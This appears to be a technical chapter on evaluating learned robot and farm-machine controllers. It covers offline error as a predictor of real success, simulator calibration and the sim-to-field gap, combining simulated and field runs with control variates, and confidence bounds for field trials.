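A change of season can make a controller perform much worse. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, trained policies to steer a car on Estonian gravel rally roads, using recordings from May to October. In November, three lidar-based policies drove between 2.8 and 4.2 kilometres per intervention. On snow, the same policies drove only 226 to 425 metres per intervention. No held-out split of the May to October recordings could have measured that drop.

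The same experiments support Wadoux's point. A lidar policy trained on the test road drove 8.4 kilometres without an intervention. If a tractor will only work in one orchard, what its controller learns about that orchard is useful, and testing it there on other days is fair.

The number of held-out sites also limits how certain the result can be. Kang held out each of three sites in turn. Adding near-infrared to colour improved the labelling of tilled paddy by 0.032 at one site and 0.010 at another but worsened it by 0.075 at the third. With three sites, the average change has to be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to pass the usual significance test, however many images each site supplies.

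### Eighty-two checkpoints on a real arm

Even with a clean split, a low error may not mean good performance on the machine. Cowling tested this on a small, low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The trained policies and the real trials come from a companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026).

Cowling held out 25 of 225 demonstrations and trained four types of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the rest. ACT predicts a sequence of actions directly, and Diffusion Policy generates one from noise. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ start from networks already trained on large collections of robot data. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on "trimmed" demonstrations, which leave out the idle seconds before the operator's first movement. In all, Cowling ran 930 rollouts of 82 checkpoints from ten ball positions,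 allowing 30 seconds for each.

More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate for every type. ACT, for instance, went from 1 success in 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. Engineers already know the number of demonstrations, so the harder test is whether the error helps predict success beyond what that number tells them. The table gives rank correlations between error and success, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more success.

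| Policy | Observed | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The first two columns are nearly the same, and no value in the last is distinguishable from zero. The last column is weak evidence on its own, since most checkpoints had only ten rollouts and a success rate from ten is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. But some policies with similar errors did perform differently. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations, with different random starting values, had errors within about 1 per cent of each other but got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

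Across the five versions at 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so versions with lower error tended to succeed less often. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

The exact figure is uncertain because, with only five versions to rank, chance would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in twelve. Cowling also scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps and ACT over 100, which favours Diffusion Policy. Comparing SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ is fairer, since both were scored over 50 steps. Their errors at 200 demonstrations were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73 per cent.

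### Failures that no recording contains

Most of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 96 per cent of rollouts for untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47 per cent for SmolVLA, but never for ACT or $\pi_{0.5}$. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because every demonstrator had moved the arm.

A tractor policy that never sets off because of the inertia problem could pass an offline test in the same way. Suppose the operator spends the first eight seconds of each recording checking the mower. The right command for those 80 images is to stand still, so the policy gets them all right. In later images the operator already has the tractor moving, so the policy can score well on those too. The fault shows only in the one or two images where the operator pulls away, which hardly affect an average over thousands of images.

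Trimming the idle seconds raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70 in matched comparisons. Its held-out error rose slightly, although the two versions had different test images, so their errors are not strictly comparable. Lighting also mattered, because the room was dimmer during the trials than during recording. In brighter light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50.

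Cowling suggests an offline test that shows the policy the opening images, in which the arm is still at rest, and checks whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared the test's results with whether the arm starts moving on a real machine.

Offline error can also penalise good driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the reasons why offline and closed-loop scores disagree. If the operator passed a fallen branch on the left, a policy that would pass it safely on the right gets a large error. In a milder case from the kiwifruit recordings, a driver returning to the centre line steers one way and then the other, and *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* notes that the correct label is ambiguous around the point where the steering changes direction.

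### Evidence from other machines

Cowling's study covers one task on one indoor arm, but Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had already given its main warning in 2021, in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They tested checkpoints throughout training in simulation, and the one with the lowest validation loss performed 10 to 100 per cent worse than the best one from the same run.

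*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for road-driving systems with both offline and simulated driving scores. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned and the human path did not significantly predict the driving score (rank correlation −0.36). An offline score that checks the planned path for collisions, road edges and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems. An orchard version could check the path against a map of the trunks. It would also have to reward progress, because otherwise a policy that keeps the machine still would score well.

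In the closest outdoor comparison, by Tampuu and colleagues, a larger steering error went with a shorter distance per intervention over 17 test drives, with a correlation of −0.76. Eight of those drives had faulty inputs, though, so the result is less useful than it looks beside Cowling's. Either a software mistake had swapped red and blue in the camera images, or the lidar had moved since training. For the other nine drives, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.71, which weakens to about −0.42 without the lidar policy that had trained on the test road. The driving results are also noisy, since one policy needed two interventions in 8.5 kilometres on one day and none on the next. The policies only steered, at a speed taken from a human's drive, so the tests could not reveal a failure to set off.

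There is even less evidence from working machines. Heydari Shahna and colleagues report only simulation results for their excavator policy. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) evaluates another excavator policy, ExACT, on recorded observations and in a motion simulator built from data. Neither study compares offline error with success in the field.

### What the cheap test is good for

The eight faulty drives are also a good argument for offline testing. After the lidar had moved, three policies' steering errors on recordings of a person driving rose from about 6 degrees to between 7.5 and 9.6, and the policies drove only 250 to 480 metres per intervention. A team can find this kind of fault before the policy steers anything if it makes such a recording after every change to the sensors and runs it through the same software the machine uses.

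Sideris, Bessai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grasp Targeting from Point Clouds for Log Pile Clearing*, trained policies in simulation to choose where a forestry crane should grasp, then ran them on three-dimensional scans from the real machine. This exposed a fault in one policy, which had trained on scans cropped tightly to the log rack and repeatedly chose the rack's rails and poles. A policy trained with a wider margin chose logs, so they put that one on the crane. The check didn't need an operator's commands, because a person could see whether the policy had chosen a log or part of the rack.

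Offline error also helps decide when to stop training. In Cowling's runs, ACT had almost stopped improving after 20 to 40 per cent of its schedule, while Diffusion Policy with 100 or more demonstrations was still improving at the end. Scoring an ACT checkpoint took about three minutes of compute time. Wrong lists of recordings and broken training runs also produce noticeably unusual error values.

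Among rollouts in which the arm had started, the error was informative even about success. For SmolVLA, the correlation between the two was −0.81. Part of this probably reflects the number of demonstrations again, since Cowling did not separate that from the error there. The correlation still seems a good reason to report starts and later success separately.

Huang and colleagues improved the measure by counting errors only in the short stretches that decide the outcome, such as the moment of grasping, and by allowing for small differences in timing. Over 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. When the policies differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error ranked them almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, compared with −0.70 for the new measure. For a mower, the decisive stretches might be entering a row or passing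 low branches.

A useful offline check can still miss failures that appear in the field. In 13 of 70 attempts on the real crane, the cloned policy that Sideris and colleagues had chosen targeted the rack or stray points in the scan.

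## Simulation and the gap to the field

A policy's errors can build up in a simulator as they would in an orchard, which doesn't happen in a test on recordings. A team can also run thousands of rollouts overnight without damaging any trees. But these rollouts test the policy only on a model of the tractor, and it may perform differently on the real machine outdoors. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-field gap.

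### What a field simulator has to reproduce

At each time step, a simulator for the mowing tractor takes the policy's steering command, works out how far the hydraulics turn the wheels, calculates the forces between tyres and ground, moves the tractor and draws the next camera image. A mistake at any of these stages affects every later image.

*AgriGen* (Bajpai, Tleiji and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated orchards, vineyards and row crops in Nvidia's Isaac Sim. It has 65 plant models, including ten apple trees and ten grapevines, and varies the terrain, planting pattern, weeds, light and ground friction. The ground is a mesh of triangles with random hills and mounds. Finer roughness comes from bump mapping, which changes how a surface looks but not its shape, so a wheel can roll over visible clods without a jolt. The wheels also don't sink into wet ground unless engineers add a soil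 model.

Simulating moving soil takes a lot of computation. *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain* (Aoshima and Servin, 2023) modelled a 15-tonne Komatsu loader filling its bucket from a pile of gravel. It represented the gravel as separate particles, at resolutions from 50 to 400 millimetres. The slowest version ran at a ten-thousandth of real time, so one second of digging took almost three hours to simulate, while the fastest ran at five times real time.

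Simulated sensors also have to make realistic errors. Sideris and colleagues added random errors to the simulated camera distances for their log crane, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 times the square of the distance in metres. That is 3.5 centimetres at 5 metres and 14 centimetres at 10. These random errors do not represent dust, which can hide an object completely. AgriGen does not vary dust either.

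Even good synthetic images differ from real ones. *CropCraft* (Bertoglio, Pierre and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to separate crops from weeds using only synthetic images and found a gap of about 10 percentage points in overlap on real field images. Adding even a few real images to the training set helped.

A simulator can be good enough for training a policy but too crude for testing one. In *LeCropFollow* (2026), a robot learned to follow rows among simulated coloured cylinders before it drove in a real cornfield. The cylinders were deliberately unlike corn so that the policy would learn to cope with poor output from the network that locates the rows. The policy's success rate among cylinders would be a poor estimate of its success rate in corn. *Agri-Sim* (2026) reports that a simulated greenhouse robot planned its movements successfully in 96 per cent of cases and completed the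 whole task in 86 per cent. It includes no experiments with a physical robot, so neither figure is yet evidence of performance in a real greenhouse.

### Calibrating a five-tonne loader

Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, calibrated a simulator for a 5-tonne John Deere skid-steer loader without a model from the manufacturer. They used it to train controllers that tip the machine onto its front wheels and drive it that way. The controllers learned by trial and error rather than from demonstrations, but a simulator for testing an imitation-learned policy needs the same kind of calibration.

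The researchers first measured the machine's wheels, wheelbase and bucket with a tape measure, and its weight and centre of mass with truck scales. The hydraulic drive was harder to measure. They recorded 107 minutes of commands and wheel speeds, including sudden steps, ramps, smooth oscillations, periods with no command and 20 minutes of balancing. They then trained a small neural network to predict the wheel speed 0.02 seconds ahead from the previous 1.8 seconds of commands and speeds. The network needed this history because the real wheels lagged 0.24 seconds behind the commands. At 5 kilometres an hour, a tractor with the same delay would travel 33 centimetres before its wheels responded to a command.

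On two recordings kept out of training, the network's average error was 0.084 and 0.085 radians per second, about twice its error on the training data. Its timing was within 0.02 seconds of the real machine's. The same commands produced almost identical wheel speeds with the loader on the ground and with its wheels in the air, so the simulator did not have to model how the load slows the hydraulics. That simplification might not work for a tractor pulling a heavy implement.

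Some uncertainty remained, so the team varied the simulated machine between training runs. They moved its centre of mass vertically by up to 2 centimetres, changed its rotational inertia by up to 10 per cent, pushed it with random forces of up to 1,000 newtons and added noise to the sensor readings. Controllers trained without sensor noise did not work reliably on the real loader.

Where a simulator has physical parameters such as tyre grip, engineers can also fit them to recorded motion. Aoshima and Servin give the usual form:

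$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\int_0^{T}\left\|y_i(t;\theta)-\hat y_i(t)\right\|_W^2\,dt$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the real machine's motion in recording $i$, $y_i$ is the simulated motion with parameters $\theta$, $K$ is the number of recordings, and $W$ weights each kind of error. A good fit does not guarantee that each parameter is right. At one speed on dry grass, too much simulated grip can cancel out simulated steering that is too slow, but the same parameters can cause errors at another speed or on wet grass. The fit therefore needs checking on recordings from other conditions.

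On the real loader, the swing onto two wheels worked in 11 of 11 attempts with the arm at 28 degrees, 12 of 12 at 31 degrees and 11 of 14 at 34 degrees. Training covered arm angles of 29 to 31 degrees. If the angle made no difference, all three failures would fall among the 14 attempts at 34 degrees about one time in 21. Lorentz and colleagues attribute the failures to the greater inertia with the arm raised.

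The loader's simulator omits tyre dynamics because these matter mainly when a machine follows a path on all four wheels. An orchard tractor does this all day, so its simulator would need a tyre model.

### A log crane in simulation and in the yard

The log crane is a more direct test of an imitation-learned policy. In each cycle, a camera scans the pile and the policy chooses where to place the grapple, how deep and at what angle. An ordinary controller then grasps the logs, lifts them and drops them in a trailer. Each cycle changes the pile, so a poor choice can make later ones harder.

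Sideris and colleagues simulated piles of 200 logs in several shapes. They based the logs' size on ten measured logs but took the friction between them from published tables. The demonstrator was a program that received the exact position of every log and always went for the highest. Its successful cycles supplied 11,366 demonstrations.

Before training, the team tried two grasps on the real crane. The crane only raked the logs when commanded to the surface of the pile, but gripped them when commanded 25 to 30 centimetres deeper. The team therefore lowered the target depths in the demonstrations. The cloned policy's training data included this correction from the field but no field images.

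In simulation, the cloned policy emptied 98 of 100 racks, while its demonstrator emptied only 63. The policy did better because it had copied only the demonstrator's successful cycles, and the demonstrator often reached repeatedly for the same isolated log and missed. Simulation also showed that predicting a single grasp position worked badly compared with scoring the points in the scan. The version that predicted a single position emptied 33, 0 and 0 racks in three training runs, partly because it aimed between two mounds.

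The team also trained the cloned policy further by trial and error, and trained another policy that way from scratch. They then tested the original cloned policy, the two new policies and a hand-written rule on the crane, running each one once on each of three pile shapes. A trial ended when the rack was empty, after three empty grasps in a row or after 30 cycles.

| Controller | Racks emptied in simulation | Logs deposited, single mound | Double mound | Flat rack | All three trials | Cycles that deposited a log |
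|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 89/100 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 62.0% | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| Cloned | 98/100 | 82.4% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 65.7% |
| Cloned, then trained further | 99/100 | 81.5% | 85.5% | 99.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| Trained from scratch | 87/100 | 86.5% | 49.5% | 98.0% | 78.0% | 76.2% |

The cloned policy's lead over the rule came almost entirely from the flat rack. Across the three shapes, the average difference is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, too small to establish which of the two would clear more logs on new piles.

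In simulation, the further training improved a score for how level the grapple hung after lifting. The gain was 0.035, about twelve standard errors. On the real crane, the same policy scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower than the cloned policy on all three piles. The standard error in simulation reflects differences between simulated piles but not errors in the simulator, which were the same in every run. Sideris and colleagues suggest that the crane's hydraulics and suspension, the friction, or the bark and knots of real logs could be responsible for the difference, but three trials are too few to separate these causes.

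The two policies also ranked differently in simulation and on the crane by share of successful cycles. In simulation, the further training lowered this share by 2.8 percentage points. On the crane, the further-trained policy succeeded in 83.6 per cent of cycles and the cloned policy in 65.7 per cent. Part of that difference arose because the cloned policy kept working on nearly empty racks, where grasps are harder. However, the cloned policy was also behind over the first fifteen cycles, with a success rate of 78 per cent against 89 per cent for the further-trained policy.

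The recorded failures point to specific faults in the simulator. Four times on the steep double mound, the cloned policy closed the grapple on more logs than it could hold, which never happened in simulation. The further-trained policy reached for the rack's base rails three times. The simulated rack had a solid floor at rail height, but the real rack's rails stood clear of the ground and were about as thick as logs.

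The policy trained from scratch did not learn from the corrected depths. On the two mounds, it aimed a median of 17 centimetres above the logs, and the team had to lower its commands by hand. Two test grasps on the crane had fixed a fault that remained after 50,000 simulated training cycles.

### FlowRow in 900 simulated episodes and eight real ones

FlowRow, the policy that proposes paths between orchard rows, has had far more simulated testing than field testing. Bajpai and colleagues built the RowNavBench benchmark from 15 AgriGen scenes of vineyards, lemon orchards and apple orchards. It has 900 episodes. The robot succeeds in an episode if it comes within a metre of the goal before time runs out, without hitting anything or leaving the field.

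FlowRow succeeded in 87 per cent of the episodes, and the best competing policy in 44 per cent. That policy was a version of an existing planner, SanD-Planner, trained first on indoor data and then on FlowRow's 178 demonstrations. Both succeeded in 99 per cent of the 300 episodes within a single row. When the goal required turning into another row, FlowRow succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes and the other policy in 24 per cent. On longer journeys that combined driving along rows with changing rows, the figures were 82 and 9 per cent. The overall scores are therefore of little use to a grower who only wants a machine to drive along one row.

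The benchmark tests new conditions, because the training fields had different layouts from the test fields and included no apple trees or weeds. But all 900 episodes share the same physics, the same simulated depth camera and a small set of plant models. With 900 episodes, chance variation is only about 2 percentage points either way, but that margin, like the standard error for the log crane, does not account for errors in the simulator.

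The field test was eight runs in apple and pear orchards. All three runs within a row succeeded, and three of the five journeys between rows finished without an intervention. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from 15 to 95 per cent, so the field result neither confirms nor contradicts the simulated 82 per cent. On a harder journey across five rows, the depth camera did not reliably detect a thin signpost near a row entrance, and a person had to intervene. In a simulator that calculates depth directly from the shapes in the scene, such a post would normally appear in the depth image.

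Simulation was more useful for changing one thing at a time. Bajpai and colleagues delayed the robot's position estimate by one and two seconds while keeping its depth images current, and repeated all 900 episodes. A controller that had followed a planned route perfectly when given exact positions did much worse with the delays, while FlowRow's performance changed comparatively little. In an orchard, a poor satellite signal often comes with dense canopy, so it would be hard to tell which had caused a failure.

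### Measuring the gap with matched runs

Success rates in simulation and in the field can differ because the simulator is inaccurate or because the two sets of runs began under different conditions. Engineers can separate these causes with matched runs, in which they record a run on the real machine, recreate its starting conditions in simulation, and compare the two runs.

The simplest version replays the recorded commands. Aoshima and Servin scanned the gravel pile before each loading, rebuilt its shape in the simulator and gave the model the operator's control inputs. They compared positions, speeds, forces, the mass in the bucket and the work done. For a signal such as the lifting force, they used the normalised error

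$$\mathcal{E}_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{\left|f_n-\hat f_n\right|}{f_{\text{norm}}}$$

where $f_n$ is the simulated value at time step $n$, $\hat f_n$ the measured one, $N$ the number of steps and $f_{\text{norm}}$ usually the largest absolute value. This formula can exaggerate a small delay. If the real tractor follows exactly the simulated path but half a second late, its position is wrong by 0.7 metres throughout at 5 kilometres an hour. Aoshima and Servin therefore also used dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axes to bring the two paths as close together as possible before measuring the distance between them. The delay still needs reporting separately, because it matters to a policy that reacts to what the camera shows.

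Over three bucket loadings, the gap between the simulator and the real machine was about 10 per cent, and simulating the gravel more finely reduced it only slightly. Whether 10 per cent is small depends on how much the real machine varies. If two real loadings with the same commands differ by 15 per cent, a 10 per cent gap is about as small as anyone could verify, but it is a serious fault if they differ by only 2 per cent.

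Replaying commands tests the model of the machine but not the policy's reactions to simulated images. Testing those reactions requires running the policy both in simulation and on the real machine. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe how to pair such runs for a robot arm. When a policy used random noise, they gave it the same seed in both runs. Because a small difference in an object's position could change the outcome, they averaged 20 simulated runs from starting points within a 2-centimetre square around the real one. An orchard team could rebuild each test row in simulation from a laser scan and vary the simulated tractor's starting position by as much as the real tractor's positioning error.

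The gap also depends on which outcome the team measures. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting*, Bashir, Ghose and colleagues (2026) trained an arm in simulation, again by trial and error, to approach lettuces from the side. Of 144 lettuces in a real greenhouse, it reached 94.4 per cent but harvested only 86.1 per cent. A simulator that covers only the reaching could predict the first figure well without helping to predict the second.

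Matched runs also show whether controllers that do better in simulation also do better in the field. Across the four log-crane controllers, the correlation between racks emptied in simulation and logs deposited by the real crane is 0.94, although four controllers are very few and one had hand-corrected depths. A correlation like this helps a team choose between controllers. But to estimate one controller's success rate, the team needs to know whether it fails on the same rows in simulation and in the field.

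### Combining simulated and field runs

Suppose the mowing tractor drives 40 rows picked at random from its operating domain, and the engineers rebuild each of them in simulation. The pairs come out as follows:

| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the field | 33 | 1 |
| Failure in the field | 3 | 3 |

The field success rate is 85 per cent, and the simulated rate on the same rows is 90. The engineers then simulate 4,000 more rows picked in the same way, and the policy succeeds in 94 per cent. So the simulator is too optimistic, but it also indicates that the 40 test rows were harder than average. The method of control variates uses both facts. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, write the estimate as

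$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

$F_i$ is the result of field run $i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), $G_i$ is the result of the paired simulated run, and $G'_j$ is the result of extra simulated run $j$. There are $n$ pairs and $k$ extra runs. $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulator gets, and $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary field average.

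Because the pairs and the extra runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var}(F-\beta G)+\frac{\beta^2}{k}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The value of $\beta$ that makes this smallest, and the variance it gives, are

$$\beta^*=\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

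where $\rho$ is the correlation between field and simulated results over the pairs. With unlimited simulation, $k/(k+n)$ approaches 1 and the variance falls by the factor $1-\rho^2$. The remaining variance comes from differences between field runs that the simulator does not predict, and more simulation cannot remove it.

For the mower, $\rho$ is 0.56 and $\beta^*$ is 0.66, so the estimate is $0.85+0.66\times(0.94-0.90)$, or 87.6 per cent. Its standard error is 4.7 percentage points instead of 5.6, the same as 58 field runs would give without simulation. This gain is uncertain because, with 40 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.74. Over that range, adding the 4,000 simulated runs would be equivalent to anything from increasing the number of field runs by a tenth to slightly more than doubling it.

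Prediction-powered inference is closely related and, in its basic form, sets $\beta$ to 1. It adds the average difference between field and simulated results over the pairs to the average simulated result. The next table shows the factor by which each approach multiplies the effective number of field runs. The last column assumes unlimited simulation and equal variance in simulated and field results.

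| Correlation $\rho$ | Best $\beta$, unlimited simulation | Best $\beta$, ten extra simulated runs per field run | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the basic form is worse than ignoring the simulator, because subtracting a poorly matched simulated result adds more noise than it removes.

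Luo and colleagues found that the correlation between simulated and real results varied widely. It was 0.995 for a self-driving car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, and 138 real episodes with 781 extra simulated ones were as informative as 807 real episodes alone. The simulator had reconstructed each scene from the car's own recordings, and the same driving policy had produced both sets of results. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs did not reduce the number of real runs needed.

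They then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to train a network that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6 per cent, because those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate.

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, combines prediction-powered inference with intervals that are valid for small numbers of trials. They tested it on a robot arm with 60 paired evaluations at a time. With a correlation of 0.72, SureSim saved over a quarter of the real evaluations. The saving would be nearly half according to the variance formula, but the formula assumes the best value of $\beta$ and doesn't allow for estimating the variance from few pairs. In a test between two simulators, where they could work out the right answer from extra runs, intervals from control variates sometimes became less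 reliable as the number of simulated runs grew. For a safety claim, SureSim is the better choice despite its smaller saving.

The same experiments show that a correlation can depend heavily on one test condition. With objects in four starting positions, a second policy had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim saved over 20 per cent of the real evaluations. Without the fourth position, the correlation was about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. That position was difficult both in simulation and in reality, and it accounted for most of the agreement between them. A mower simulator might likewise predict correctly that steep rows are harder than flat ones but fail to predict which flat rows are harder than others.

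Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose weighting field results using predictions from a varied set of simulators, which need not match reality closely. The simulators predict whether the next field result will be above or below the running average, and a more confident prediction gives that result more weight. This beats the plain average only if it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias that the weights introduce. The bias depends on how the weights relate to the real outcomes, which is hard to check with few field runs.

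### Conditions missing from the field runs

The control-variate estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, as long as the paired rows and the extra simulated rows come from the same mixture of conditions. The two simulated averages then cancel in expectation, leaving the true field rate. If the extra rows include conditions that the field rows did not, the averages no longer cancel. Choosing $\beta$ from the same pairs also adds a very small bias.

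Suppose 30 per cent of the rows in the operating domain are wet, but all the field runs took place in dry ones. The true and simulated success rates are:

| | Field | Simulation | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry rows | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Wet rows | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The true rate over the whole domain is 84.5 per cent. Simulation alone gives 94.9 per cent. The dry pairs show that the simulator is 2 points too optimistic, so with $\beta=1$ the corrected estimate is 92.9. If $w$ is the share of wet rows, $G$ a simulated rate and $F$ a field rate, the remaining error is

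$$w\left[(G_{\text{wet}}-F_{\text{wet}})-(G_{\text{dry}}-F_{\text{dry}})\right]=0.3\,(0.30-0.02)=0.084$$

The method has applied the dry-row correction to wet rows. More simulation, or more field runs in dry rows, would only narrow the interval around 92.9 per cent. Pairing some runs in wet rows would correct the estimate, as long as wet rows make up the same share of the pairs as of the extra simulated runs, or the engineers calculate estimates for wet and dry rows separately and then combine them.

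An overall figure can be correct because errors cancel. If the simulator is 10 points too optimistic on slopes and 10 points too pessimistic on flat ground, and half the rows are on each, the average correction is zero and the overall rate is right. An estimate for sloping orchards alone would still need its own pairs.

A team can easily break the common-mixture requirement without noticing. Badithela and colleagues paired about 120 real objects with digital copies but took their extra simulated objects from other collections. They removed objects with no counterpart in the real set, which makes the two groups similar but doesn't make them random samples from the same population. An orchard team would face the same problem if it tested the tractor at three nearby farms and filled the simulator with generated orchards from AgriGen.

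Luo and colleagues add that test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, and that their method estimates averages, not rare extremes. If a dangerous condition occurs in one row per thousand, a random sample of 40 field rows has only a 4 per cent chance of including it, so finding such conditions takes a deliberate search.

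## Field trials and what their counts prove

Every method of correcting a simulator relies on field trials. A trial's success count is useful only if the testers decided beforehand what to count and where, and even then it usually proves less than you would expect from the number of runs.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose the mowing tractor's engineers want to show that it can mow a row unaided. They first freeze the policy and define the task in writing. The tractor starts on the headland, the strip at the edge of the orchard where machines turn, and finishes when the mower has passed the last tree. A run succeeds if the tractor finishes within three minutes, touches no trunk, misses no strip of grass wider than 10 centimetres and needs no help.

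Testers have to decide which failures count before the first run, because almost any failure can look like an exception afterwards. An engineer who has watched the tractor succeed all morning may well leave out a failure in which it stopped for a thistle.

The engineers list the rows in the operating domain, from as many orchards as they can get access to, and draw from the list at random, because a grower asked to choose would probably offer tidy rows near the gate. They also draw the days at random, and they don't postpone for overnight rain because wet grass is within this tractor's domain.

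The supervisor has a written rule on when to take over. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which version of the policy was driving watches the video and labels each run as a success, an unfinished row, a takeover, a contact with a tree or a dangerous failure, such as driving out of the orchard. A run is void only if something outside the machine caused the problem, such as a van parked across the headland, and the testers then repeat it on the same row. A dirty lens counts as a failure because the lens on the buyer's tractor can get dirty too.

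The plan also fixes the number of runs. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) warn against testing until enough runs have succeeded, and against testing while conditions gradually change, such as at sunset.

### From a count to a bound

If the tractor succeeds in all ten of its runs, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 100 per cent, which nobody should believe. Clopper and Pearson published a more useful figure in 1934: the success rate at which a result at least this good would happen only 5 per cent of the time. With $s$ successes in $n$ independent runs, this lower bound $p_L$ is the solution of

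$$\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.05$$

If no run fails, the equation becomes $p_L^{\,n}=0.05$. For ten runs, $p_L=0.05^{1/10}=0.74$, so ten successes in ten runs show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate exceeds 74 per cent. The best result any log-crane controller could have achieved in its trials was three successes in three runs, which would give a lower bound of 37 per cent.

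| Runs | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 49% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% | 72% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| 300 | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The engineers can use the same equation to plan a trial. The shortest trial that can show a success rate of at least 95 per cent is 59 runs without a failure. But a policy with a true success rate of 98 per cent has only a 30 per cent chance of passing, so this trial would usually reject a good policy. A trial of 153 runs that allows up to three failures supports the same claim and gives that policy a 63 per cent chance of passing.

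Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound. They tested a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with unfamiliar objects on the table. When none of the other objects was red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, for a lower bound of 64.1 per cent. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, for a lower bound of 3.5 per cent. Their method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the bound as tight as possible on average. Because of that random number, two teams with 38 successes in 50 can publish different bounds, anywhere from 64 to 66 per cent. For a tractor sold to the public, a slightly looser bound that anyone can recompute seems preferable.

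The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled, so fifty runs in dry rows give no bound for wet rows.

### Twenty passes in the same field

The binomial bound requires independent runs, and runs in the same field are not independent. A tractor that handles the slope, light and pruning style on its first pass will probably handle them on the next 19.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same field. It is 0 if the field makes no difference and 1 if all runs in a field end the same way. With $m$ runs in each field, the variance of the overall success rate is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent runs. The trial is therefore about as informative as a smaller number of independent runs:

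$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the tractor completes 120 passes without a failure, 20 in each of six fields, and $\rho$ is 0.3. Then $n_{\text{eff}}=120/6.7$, or about 18, and the lower bound falls from 97.5 per cent to roughly 85 per cent.

| Fields | Passes in each | Effective number | Lower bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 85% |
| 6 | 40 | 19 | 85% |
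| 12 | 10 | 32 | 91% |
| 24 | 5 | 55 | 95% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 97.5% |

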